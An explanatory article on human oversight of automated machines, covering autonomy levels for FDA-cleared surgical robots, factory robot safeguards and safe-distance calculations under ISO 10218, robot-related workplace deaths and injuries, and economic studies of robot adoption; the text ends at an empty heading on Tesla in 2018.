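# Human oversight of automated machines in factories and hospitals

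## How control is divided between a person and a machine

Human oversight of an automated machine means the arrangements by which a person can understand, watch, correct or stop the machine and answer for its use. Factories need such arrangements for robot arms that weld, lift and pack, and for cameras that pick out faulty goods on a line. Hospitals need them for surgical robots, the first of which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 1993. That robot, AESOP, positioned the surgeon's camera inside the body. Surgeons now operate through robot arms, and some people with diabetes wear pumps that set their insulin dose automatically. In nearly all of these cases a person is still in charge, but that can mean anything from making every movement of the machine to pressing start and watching a screen.

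### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a common way to describe the division. It splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function separately and to a different degree. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes the work that people do as well as replacing some of it.

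Two production lines can both be "partly automated" and leave the worker with quite different jobs. On a bottle-filling line with no automation, a worker looks at each bottle, judges whether it is full enough, decides whether to reject it and lifts rejected bottles off the belt. A camera and software that measures the fill level can take over the looking and judging. If the software only lights a lamp, the worker still decides and lifts. If its signal also triggers an air jet that blows the bottle off the belt, the machine performs all four functions. The plant could instead automate only the removal, so that the worker looks, judges and decides, then presses a button to fire the jet.

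Medical machines differ in the same way. A program that marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray automates analysis and leaves the treatment decision to a doctor. A surgical robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements automates part of the action and little else. An insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it automates all four functions, within limits that people set in advance. Engineers call this last arrangement closed-loop control, in which the machine measures a result and adjusts its action to reach a target. *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of human factors in robotic surgery, applies the four functions to the operating room and recommends that manufacturers declare, for each automated function, the conditions it needs, how it can fail, how control returns to a person, and who supervises it.

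### Moving, approving and watching

In teleoperation, a person makes every movement through a console and the machine reproduces it. A worker behind a shielded window teleoperates a remote arm to handle radioactive material. A surgeon does the same at the console of the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, whose instruments move only when the surgeon's hands do.

In shared control, a person moves the tool by hand while the machine limits or corrects the movement. On a car assembly line, a worker can steer a dashboard into place while an assist arm carries its weight and blocks any movement that would knock it against the door frame. In dentistry, a robot arm can keep a drill on the planned line. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes systems in which the dentist holds the handpiece throughout, while the arm steadies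 it and limits where it can go.

In supervised autonomy, the machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a welding robot runs its program behind a fence with an operator at the stop button, and a surgical robot mills bone for an artificial joint while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor.

Two further terms describe what a machine does when the person overseeing it doesn't respond. A machine with a person in the loop needs approval to act, so it waits. For example, an inspection system sets a suspect part aside until an inspector agrees to scrap it, and a biopsy robot proposes where the needle should go and waits for the urologist to approve. When the person is on the loop, the machine acts unless someone intervenes. The air jet on the bottling line works this way, as does the insulin pump, which keeps dosing unless its wearer suspends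 it.

A machine can switch from one arrangement to the other within an hour. A surgeon using a bone-milling robot is in the loop when approving the plan and on the loop once the cutter is turning. Describing the machine as a whole as having "a human in the loop" may therefore be accurate for only one moment in its work.

### The scale from 0 to 5

Medical robots also have a single scale, which is now the field's main reference point. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Medical robotics*, an editorial that grew out of a meeting in Washington the year before. Medical robots had no numbered levels of automation at the time, although self-driving cars already did.

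The lower levels mostly concern movement. A level 0 machine follows the user's commands. At level 1 it guides or restrains the movement, but the person keeps continuous control. At level 2 the person's control is intermittent. For example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon watches and intervenes if necessary. From level 3 upwards, the scale concerns decisions. A level 3 system proposes several strategies for a person to choose from, or a single one for the person to approve. At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor, much as a trainee operates under a senior surgeon. A level 5 robot performs an entire operation without needing a human, which Yang and colleagues called science fiction.

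Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) revised these definitions in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* and used them to classify the surgical robots on the American market. The table shows both versions and the number of robots Lee and colleagues found at each level.

| Level | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Machine follows the user's commands; includes teleoperation | No robotic equipment at all | Outside the review |
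| 1 | Machine gives mechanical guidance; person has continuous control | Surgeon controls every movement; includes teleoperation | 42 |
| 2 | Machine performs a specific task that a person starts | Machine performs preprogrammed actions that the surgeon selects | 4 |
| 3 | Machine generates strategies; person selects or approves | Machine proposes plans for the individual patient, then carries out the approved one | 3 |
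| 4 | Machine makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | Machine selects the best plan, obtains approval and can finish without help | 0 |
| 5 | Machine performs an entire operation; no human needed | Machine plans and operates without prior approval | 0 |

Lee and colleagues got these numbers by screening 37,981 records from FDA databases, covering clearance decisions from January 2015 onwards, and identifying 49 distinct robots. Fifteen of the 49 had first been cleared before 2015 and were cleared again with new capabilities. Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip implants, one takes prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only the bone-milling robot was new in the period. Of the 34 entirely new robots, 30 were at level 1 and three were at level 2. The first two at level 2 were cleared in 2017, and Lee and colleagues see the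 three as a sign of a gradual shift towards automated tasks.

Forty-four of the 49 robots (90%) came to market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The other five used the De Novo route, for devices with no such predecessor. Only 19 robots (39%) had accompanying clinical testing data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Surgeons may still have studied the other 30 in patients, since they go on publishing results long after a device is cleared.

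The classification has some weaknesses. One researcher screened the records and grouped them by robot. Each robot is also given the highest level that any of its features reaches. The Senhance, a console-driven system for abdominal surgery, has automated camera control among its listed features and is rated level 2, although the surgeon still moves the instruments. The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet once the surgeon has completed the treatment map, is also rated level 2.

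Lee and colleagues' search ended in December 2023, and the total has since changed a little. According to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026), a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, the FDA has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems. That figure may use a different definition of a robot, since Lee and colleagues left out, for instance, robots that deliver radiation, because they make no incision. Their count still seems to be the one in use for the split by level. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026), a review from August, relies on it and calls it the most rigorous mapping available. The FDA is still gathering views on the subject, and held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots on December 2 and 3, 2026.

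### Disputed labels

The two definitions of level 0 in the table differ on where to put teleoperated robots, the most common kind in surgery. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at level 0, even when the machine scales down the surgeon's movements, because the output is still the movement the surgeon wanted. Lee and colleagues keep level 0 for surgery without a robot and count teleoperation as assistance, at level 1. Other writers have put it at either level. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (2024) lists console surgery under level 0, alongside ordinary open surgery, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026) puts most commercial systems at level 0. Lee's figure of 86% at level 1 differs from this mostly because of the numbering, rather than because the machines have changed.

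The FDA has tended to avoid the word "robot". Since 2015 it has preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. When it announced the clearance of one such device, it wrote that the device "is not actually a robot". Lee and colleagues object that this description of the surgeon's control no longer fits every machine the agency has cleared, and the bone mill is a fair example of one it doesn't fit.

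The disagreement is sharper at the higher levels of autonomy. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put autonomous bone milling at level 4, where Lee and colleagues found no robots. They also put laser eye surgery at level 4, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the laser then cuts as programmed. They do so because the machine does the cutting, not the surgeon's hand. They call pacemakers "level 5 in all but name" because a pacemaker senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. In their view, medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without calling them autonomous.

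This is hard to dispute as a point about what patients already live with, but it is weaker as a reading of the scale. By both definitions in the table, a level 4 machine makes some of the choices, but Gumbs and colleagues describe a surgeon who validates the milling plan before the robot starts. That puts the milling robot at level 3 or perhaps lower, since the review of dental implant robots assigns level 2 to machines that drill into the jaw by themselves, following a plan made before the operation. The pacemaker fits the scale no better, because it is fully independent at one narrow job, while Yang and colleagues reserved level 5 for a machine that could do the whole work of a surgeon.

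Much of this confusion arises because the scale compresses the four functions into one number. A writer who looks mainly at acting will give a bone mill a higher number than one who looks at deciding. It would be more informative to say that the mill proposes a plan, the surgeon approves it, and the mill does all the cutting automatically.

### Why a level does not measure risk

Other things being equal, a machine at a higher level may be more dangerous, because a person has the chance to stop fewer of its errors. But risk also depends on how much harm an error would do. The hair-transplant robot is at level 3, and a misjudgment may lose the patient one follicle, whereas a slip with a level 1 console robot for chest surgery can open a major blood vessel. Harm also varies within a level. At level 2, a badly aimed waterjet can injure a patient far more seriously than a badly aimed camera. Lee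 and colleagues acknowledge that, on their own scale, "risk is ultimately procedure-specific".

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with a possible framework for assessing risk along two axes. The first is what the software does, in four steps of increasing autonomy: it informs, directs someone's action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* compares this framework with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which bases risk on the probability and severity of harm. The level of autonomy mainly affects the probability of harm.

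### Responsible, accountable, liable

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it or see that it gets done, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain to other people what was done and why. Liability is exposure to a legal claim or penalty, and it normally arises after something has gone wrong. *Ethical Dilemmas and Legal Responsibilities in Patient Care* (2025) makes much the same distinctions for hospitals, and notes that a clinician can meet every legal duty and still fall short ethically, or the reverse.

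Suppose a milling robot cuts a knee at the wrong angle because a technician loaded the wrong patient's scan. The technician was responsible for loading the right scan, and the surgeon for checking the plan before approving it. The surgeon must explain to the patient what happened, and so is accountable even for the technician's part. Who pays for the harm is a separate question. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, keeps the surgeon as the final decision-maker but notes that a developer may also be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn, and a hospital for careless implementation.

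In a factory, responsibility, accountability and legal liability for an injury can fall on different people or firms. An operator may be responsible for checking that nobody is inside the fence before restarting a robot, and a plant manager may be accountable for a shift pattern that left the operator 20 seconds to check. The injured person might claim against the employer or against the integrator, the firm that combined the robot, its tools and its guards into a working installation.

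People keep the duty to explain what a robot did, even when it does the cutting or welding. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* (2026) adds that a court cannot punish a robot, so culpability has to fall on the people who created or operated it. Those people are easier to identify if someone wrote down the division of work beforehand. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want hospitals that work with robots to state explicitly who started a task, who approved each handover, who stepped in when the task went wrong, and who remained accountable for the final clinical decision.

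## How factory robots are kept from injuring people

Most factory robot arms follow their programmed path even if someone is standing in it, and a large one can kill a person without noticeably slowing down. An operator at the stop button may not react in time, so engineers rely first on safeguards that don't depend on anyone noticing the danger. Some keep people away from a moving robot, and others slow or stop it when someone comes close.

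The main international standard for these safeguards is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build them into installations. The standard excludes medical robots. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the 2011 editions.

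### Fences, gates and light beams

The simplest safeguard is a fence around everything the robot can reach. People still have to go inside to clear jams and change tools, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous action until a condition is met. Opening the gate stops the robot, which can't restart while the gate is open. Some gates also stay locked until the arm has stopped.

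Closing the gate in the fence around a robot's cell shouldn't restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. The operator has to press a separate reset button, which should be outside the fence, where no one inside can reach it and the operator can see the whole cell.

Gates are slow to use where people or parts pass every minute. A light curtain replaces the gate with a row of infrared beams across the opening, and the robot stops if anything breaks a beam. Integrators can program the curtain to ignore broken beams briefly while a pallet passes, but if that interval is too long, a person can follow the pallet in. A laser scanner detects people across an area of floor. Integrators usually give it an outer warning field, where a person's presence slows the robot, and an inner protective field, where it stops the robot.

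### Four ways to share a space

Some jobs need a person and a robot in the same place, such as fitting a seal to a heavy casting that the robot holds up. Engineers have four methods for keeping the person safe in these jobs.

With a monitored stop, the robot halts when someone enters its work area, but its motors stay powered while the controller checks that the arm isn't moving. If the arm moves, the controller cuts the power. Once the person leaves, the robot can resume without a full restart, which suits a station where a worker loads a part every minute or so.

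Hand guiding is a form of shared control in which the worker steers the robot's arm with a handle near the tool. The arm moves only while the worker holds down a switch.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving while people are nearby, but slows it as they get closer. In the simplest version, the robot's speed increases linearly with a person's distance, from zero at the edge of the protective field to full speed at the edge of the warning field. The robot runs at half speed when a person is halfway between the two edges.

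The fourth method, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard it can hit or squeeze them.

### Calculating a safe distance

For speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person walking towards it gets there. The minimum distance is:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances

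The reaction time runs from the moment the scanner could first detect the person until the brakes engage. Both the person and the robot keep moving at full speed during that time, and the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. Engineers normally assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The allowances cover measurement error and the distance that a hand or arm can reach into the field before the scanner detects it.

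Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and allowances add 0.2 metres. The table gives the distance at that speed and at half that speed. With the same braking force, halving the speed halves the stopping time and cuts the stopping distance to a quarter.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
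| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.15) = 0.40 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 0.69 m |

When the robot runs at half speed, the person can work 40 centimetres closer, but each long movement of the arm takes about twice as long. Slowing the robot further helps less and less. Even a robot that is barely moving must stay 36 centimetres from the person, because the person still covers 16 centimetres during the reaction time and the allowances don't shrink.

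A larger distance lets the robot move faster but can still reduce output, because people passing by will keep stopping the robot if its protective field reaches into a walkway. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, looked for the best compromise in two working factory cells. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts. Software then replayed their paths against fields of different sizes, counted the stops each field would have caused, and compared the time lost to those stops with the time lost by running the robot more slowly.

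In one cell the software recommended reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity across the two cells rose by an average of 9% over the test period. The underlying data is under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from the new fields. Bajrami and colleagues failed to recruit any other companies, partly because changing an approved safety layout means repeating its risk assessment, which the two participating companies were reluctant to do.

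Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) want to change how robots predict a person's movement. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, they argue that standard monitoring causes unnecessary stops because it assumes that people walk at a constant speed. Their method also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will get while the robot brakes. They tested two versions in simulation and on a real arm, and the better one slowed the robot as needed while keeping it much closer to its planned path.

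### When the robot may touch someone

For power and force limiting, ISO sets force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, with separate limits for transient and quasi-static contact. In transient contact, the robot bumps into someone who is free to recoil. In quasi-static contact, it traps part of the person's body against an object such as a table.

The limits on how hard a robot may press on each part of the body come from pain thresholds, the points at which pressure begins to hurt, so they are stricter than limits meant only to prevent injury. To apply them, an integrator works out where the robot could hit or trap someone and which part of the body would be there. The integrator then has the robot strike a measuring device with springs and padding that imitate the body. If the reading is too high, the integrator can slow the robot, round off its edges or cover it with something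 soft.

A sharp tool can make the pressure limit almost impossible to meet because it concentrates force on a small area. A force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, produces 10 newtons per square centimetre over a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 10,000 on a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center mounted screwdrivers, knives and needles on a lightweight robot arm and tested them on materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026) reports that the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue when collision detection was off.

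An arm that is safe to work beside when fitted with a foam gripper can be dangerous when fitted with a knife. For this reason, ISO (2025) has replaced the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2 with "collaborative application", which includes the tool, the workpiece and the program as well as the arm. Low force limits also mean low speeds, so Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or an ordinary fence will often suit faster work better.

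### Stops and switches that people control

Emergency stops are large red buttons on the control panel and around the robot's cell. Unlike a light curtain, an emergency stop works only if someone sees the danger and presses the button. If that takes one second, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels a metre in that time. The button is also no use if nobody is there to press it. In 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker, the first robot-related death in the United States. The robot kept running, and nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes, as Layne (2023) recounts in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*.

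Programmers sometimes have to stand beside a robot while it moves, to teach it a position or watch a test run. They hold a control with a three-position enabling switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. In the usual manual mode, the robot is also limited to 250 millimetres per second. The 2025 standard allows a faster manual mode for checking a program, but not for production, and the programmer must still use the enabling switch.

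The safest way to maintain a machine is to cut off its energy altogether. In a procedure called lockout, the worker switches off the supply and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as compressed air, supports any part that could fall, and tries to start the machine to check that it will not run.

### How reliable a safeguard has to be

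A light curtain can't protect anyone if the relay behind it is stuck, so engineers rate the whole safety function, from the sensor through the controller to the brakes, by how likely it is to fail dangerously. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). At level b, the average probability of a dangerous failure is below one in 100,000 per hour. At level d, it is below one in a million per hour, or less than one failure in about 114 years of continuous running.

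Engineers calculate this probability from the failure rates of the parts, the share of faults that the system's self-checks detect, and whether a second circuit can stop the robot if the first one fails. In the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, level d was the general requirement for all robots. The 2025 edition keeps it for most robots but accepts level b for a new class of small, slow ones, Class I. Their arms weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

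These calculations work well for parts that wear out or break, but much less well for a camera system that has learned to recognise people from example images. Even when every part is working, such a system can fail to recognise someone who is crouching, half hidden behind a pallet or wearing the same colour as the wall. No component has a known failure rate for that kind of mistake. A laser scanner is easier to rate because it only has to detect that something is inside a boundary, whatever it is.

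To show with 95% confidence that the learned system fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need to test it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure. With 1,000 cameras running day and night, that would take four months. The tests would also have to include the lighting, clothing and postures found in the factory, and engineers might have to start again if they retrained the software.

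Bajrami and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their camera, which used a learned model, out of the safety system. The existing laser scanner still stopped the robot, and a safety engineer reviewed the camera's recommended field before anyone made the change. A camera error could lead to a poor recommendation but couldn't stop the scanner from working. The two companies agreed to the trial only on that condition.

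### What changed in 2025

ISO has moved most of its detailed rules for people and robots sharing a space from a separate document, the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, into Part 2 of ISO 10218. The separation formula is in a mandatory annex, so an integrator who claims to meet the standard has to use it. The contact limits kept their values and are formally only guidance, but the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure forces and pressures. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the 2016 specification as published, with the status "to be revised".

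The new edition is also the first to cover cybersecurity. Integrators must assess the threat of an intruder getting into a robot's controller and switching off its safety functions. The list of tasks they must consider in a risk assessment has grown from 10 to 22, and now includes installing software and dismantling the cell. Hartmann and colleagues expect all this to make even simple installations more expensive, though they note that leading manufacturers had already adopted many of the requirements from drafts. The United States has adopted both parts in full as a national standard, which ANSI, the American standards institute, lists as replacing its 2012 edition.

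### Deaths and injuries

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017. Layne searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. Thirty-four of the deaths involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. According to the case descriptions, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker in 32 of the deaths.

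At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59%) happened during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 cases where the type of maintenance was described, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance accounted for 8 of the 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of the 22 in the second. This increase may not mean that maintenance became more dangerous, because the descriptions of the later deaths were also more detailed.

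Layne believes the total is too low because some descriptions probably lacked the search words. NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine. The two counts may have defined "robot" differently, since there is no agreed definition.

Maintenance accounts for many of these deaths. A fence protects people during normal production, but maintenance takes them inside it. Some faults appear only when the power is on, so a worker looking for one has a reason not to lock the machine out. A robot waiting for a signal can also look switched off. In one death that investigators examined, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the worker. In another, a moulding machine began its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. A third worker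 was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. Layne's main advice for traditional robots is to keep people out of the guarded area and to use full shutdown and lockout for any non-routine work.

Deaths have continued since 2017. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists the deaths of a worker caught in a robotic palletiser in January 2021 and another crushed by a spot-welding robot in September 2022. The list comes from a keyword search and includes deaths that robots didn't cause, so it can't be used to extend Layne's count.

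Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that American employers sent to the regulator from 2015 to 2022. It calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and for measures to reduce finger amputations. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

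*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest American study. Its reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. About 85% of the claims involved only medical treatment or no more than a week off work, and one was for a death. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, and overexertion, such as straining to load parts, caused another 21%. At least 202 claims involved a robot that had no power at the time, so many of these injuries were not caused by a robot's movement.

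Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for more than a week off work fell by 61%. Better safety standards may have helped, as Suresh and colleagues think. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how many people worked near robots or for how long, and the decline could also reflect changes in Ohio's factories. Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but they used "collaboration" broadly, so this doesn't mean that force-limited arms caused three-quarters of the injuries.

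Temporary agency workers placed in factories made 98 of the claims. Agency workers often know the site less well and have had less safety training, so it is risky to rely on everyone remembering to stay out of a robot's reach.

### A death at a die-casting machine

In 1984 a robot killed an operator at an American die-casting plant. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) called it the first publicly documented such death in the country, because the 1979 case was not yet widely known.

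The operator had 15 years of die-casting experience and had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. The hydraulic robot took each finished casting out of the die-casting machine and passed it to a trimming machine.

In a case reported by the US public health agency CDC (1985), an operator entered a robot's working area without switching off or locking out the power. The agency judged that the barrier around the area was probably less effective at stopping people who meant to enter than those who wandered in.

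A fixed steel pole stood inside the robot's working area. As the robot moved, its back end fatally trapped the operator against the pole. CDC found that neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised this danger. It would have been easy to miss because the casting and the gripper were at the front of the robot and the pole was behind it.

Two of the safeguards described above could have prevented the death. An interlocked gate would have stopped the robot when the operator went in. Lockout would have kept it still, but only if the operator chose to use it. The plant could also have moved the pole or limited how far the robot could turn, leaving enough room for a person behind the robot. That would have kept even someone who climbed over the fence with the power on from being crushed against the pole. Part 2 of ISO 10218 now has a separate clause on preventing people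 from becoming trapped inside the guarded space.

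## What automation gains in factories and what work it leaves to people

Companies accept the expense and lost output from fences, scanners and reduced speeds because they expect the gains from a robot to be larger. Economists have tested this expectation mainly by comparing firms that bought robots with firms that didn't. But thriving firms are more likely to buy robots, so some of the gap between the two groups would exist even without the robots.

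### Firms with and without robots

The most recent large comparison, *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), uses Dutch records from 2009 to 2020. It found that firms with robots produced about 15% more than similar firms without them and employed about 4% more people, which works out to roughly 11% more output per worker (1.15 ÷ 1.04).

A firm counted as an adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots in total. This threshold is low, though the import price leaves out installation and programming, which can cost far more than the robot. A factory that bought its robot through a Dutch integrator would probably count as a non-adopter, which would make the measured gain too small. The results were very similar with other thresholds and after accounting for firms' spending on computers and other machinery.

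The estimated effect of robots on wages depends heavily on the comparison used. Wages for routine manual workers appeared to fall by 5.4% after their firm adopted robots, while other workers' wages appeared to rise by 3.4%. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the effects shrank to a 1% fall and a 1.5% rise. Even before adopting robots, these firms employed people with higher earning potential, particularly in jobs that robots don't do.

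Earlier studies also found gains in output. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and confirmed that the better-performing firms were the ones that adopted robots. To allow for this, they gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand, then compared changes in output between the two groups. Adopters' output rose by 20–25% within four years and their employment by about 10%, while firms without robots lost jobs. The method can't correct for anything missing from the records, such as a large new contract that leads a firm to buy robots and hire people in the same year.

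*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, which covers French firms from 1994 to 2013, suggests that rising demand can make robots appear to create jobs, because it led firms to import robots and hire staff at the same time. When the analysis isolated automation that rising demand didn't cause, robots still raised output per worker but reduced employment. The productivity gain therefore looks more reliable than the job gain.

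It is less clear that the gains come from robots in particular rather than from new machinery in general. Choi and Maassen, in *Are Robots Special*, found that the effects of robots in Swedish firms were similar to those measured in France. They then ran the same comparison on many other kinds of equipment and found that several had comparable effects on employment and productivity.

The gains look smaller still when researchers pool the evidence. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, collected 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had so far given productivity "at best, a small boost". Schneider also found strong signs that positive results were more likely to be published. Schneider works for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, which had little reason to want that result.

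An early study that Schneider reviews, by Graetz and Michaels (2018), estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. The estimated effect halved when other economists repeated the analysis using only industries with significant numbers of robots. Another team extended the analysis to 2017 and found much weaker gains after 2008. Schneider sees a pattern of diminishing returns, which makes sense if companies automate the easiest jobs first.

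This is consistent with the Dutch result. Schneider's measure is a correlation, so it can't be read as a percentage gain, and many of the 85 studies cover whole industries or countries. A firm can gain 15% partly by taking orders from its rivals, but in a national total the rivals' losses cancel out that part of the gain.

### Measuring a single line

Plants use a measure called overall equipment effectiveness to judge how well a particular robot cell works, because company accounts can't show this. It multiplies three ratios: the share of planned time that the machine runs (availability), its actual speed relative to its rated speed (performance), and the share of its output that passes inspection (quality).

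Suppose a machine rated at 10 parts a minute is scheduled for a 480-minute shift. It runs for 432 minutes, an availability of 0.90. It averages 9.5 parts a minute, 0.95 of its rated speed, and so makes 4,104 parts. If 99% of them are good, the shift yields 4,063 good parts out of a possible 4,800, and the effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.85.

A faster robot can lower this figure. If the plant runs the machine at its full rated speed but the extra jams cut availability to 0.84, effectiveness falls to 0.83. The measure also leaves out labour, so a line that reaches 0.85 with one technician scores the same as a line that needs six people to reach it.

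The evidence is weakest for gains in quality. The Dutch and Spanish studies measured output and jobs, not defects, and the impressive defect rates that people cite mostly come from companies describing their own plants.

### Injuries and the pace of work

Robots take over some of the most dangerous jobs in a factory, such as welding, lifting and feeding presses, so injuries should fall. Compensation claims for robot-related injuries in Ohio halved over 20 years, but those claims don't measure how many injuries robots prevented.

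Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and Wang (2022), in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, compared American local labour markets and found about 1.2 fewer work injuries a year per 100 workers where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher. Those areas also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol. An injury rate can fall because robots have taken over the dangerous parts of people's jobs or because the people who did dangerous jobs no longer work there, and a regional comparison can't fully separate the two.

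In warehouses, machines can make work easier and faster at once. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, low wheeled robots carry shelves to workers who stand at a station and pick out the items. The workers no longer walk miles of aisles, but they lose the pauses that walking gave them. The news organisation Reveal reported in 2020 that expected picking rates had risen from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400. It also found that serious injuries were about 50% more common at robotic sites than at others from 2016 to 2019. Amazon disputed Reveal's account of its safety record.

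Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found a more mixed result for Amazon's warehouses. Severe injuries were about 40% lower at robotic sites, but less severe injuries were about 77% higher. Some of the disagreement with Reveal may come from definitions, since Reveal's "serious" injuries included those that only put a worker on restricted duties. A possible explanation for the mixed result is that workers at robotic sites walk less and repeat the same reach more often, which could lead to fewer falls and collisions but more strained shoulders and wrists.

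### The work that remains

People have to set up an automated line before it can make anything. When a plant switches products, technicians change grippers, load programs, calibrate cameras and run test parts until the results are acceptable. This can take minutes on a well-designed line, or weeks when the plant launches a new model.

Once the line is running, most of the human work comes from problems the designers didn't plan for. A carton arrives crushed, two parts stick together, or a supplier changes a coating and the gripper starts to slip. Some of these problems stop the machine, and a person has to clear the jam, often by going inside the safety fence. For others, someone has to decide, for example, whether a scratched part is good enough to use. Maintenance workers grease joints, replace worn cables and look for faults that come and go.

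People also decide when to stop a line that is still running. Suppose a robot that applies sealant to car doors starts leaving a thinner bead, still just within tolerance. On a line that builds a car a minute, a ten-minute stop loses ten cars of production. Waiting two hours for the shift change avoids that loss, but if the bead falls out of tolerance in the meantime, the plant has 120 cars to check and perhaps reseal. The robot's controller has no information about the repair bill or the customer's deadline, so a supervisor has to weigh them.

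In *The ‘Dark Factory’ Myth*, Nieves (2026) says that the hardest tasks to automate in car plants are still handling flexible components, dealing with unexpected defects and launching new products. Nieves runs Plus One Robotics, which sells robots that request help from remote human supervisors, and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is also consistent with what happened at Tesla.

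### Tesla in 2018

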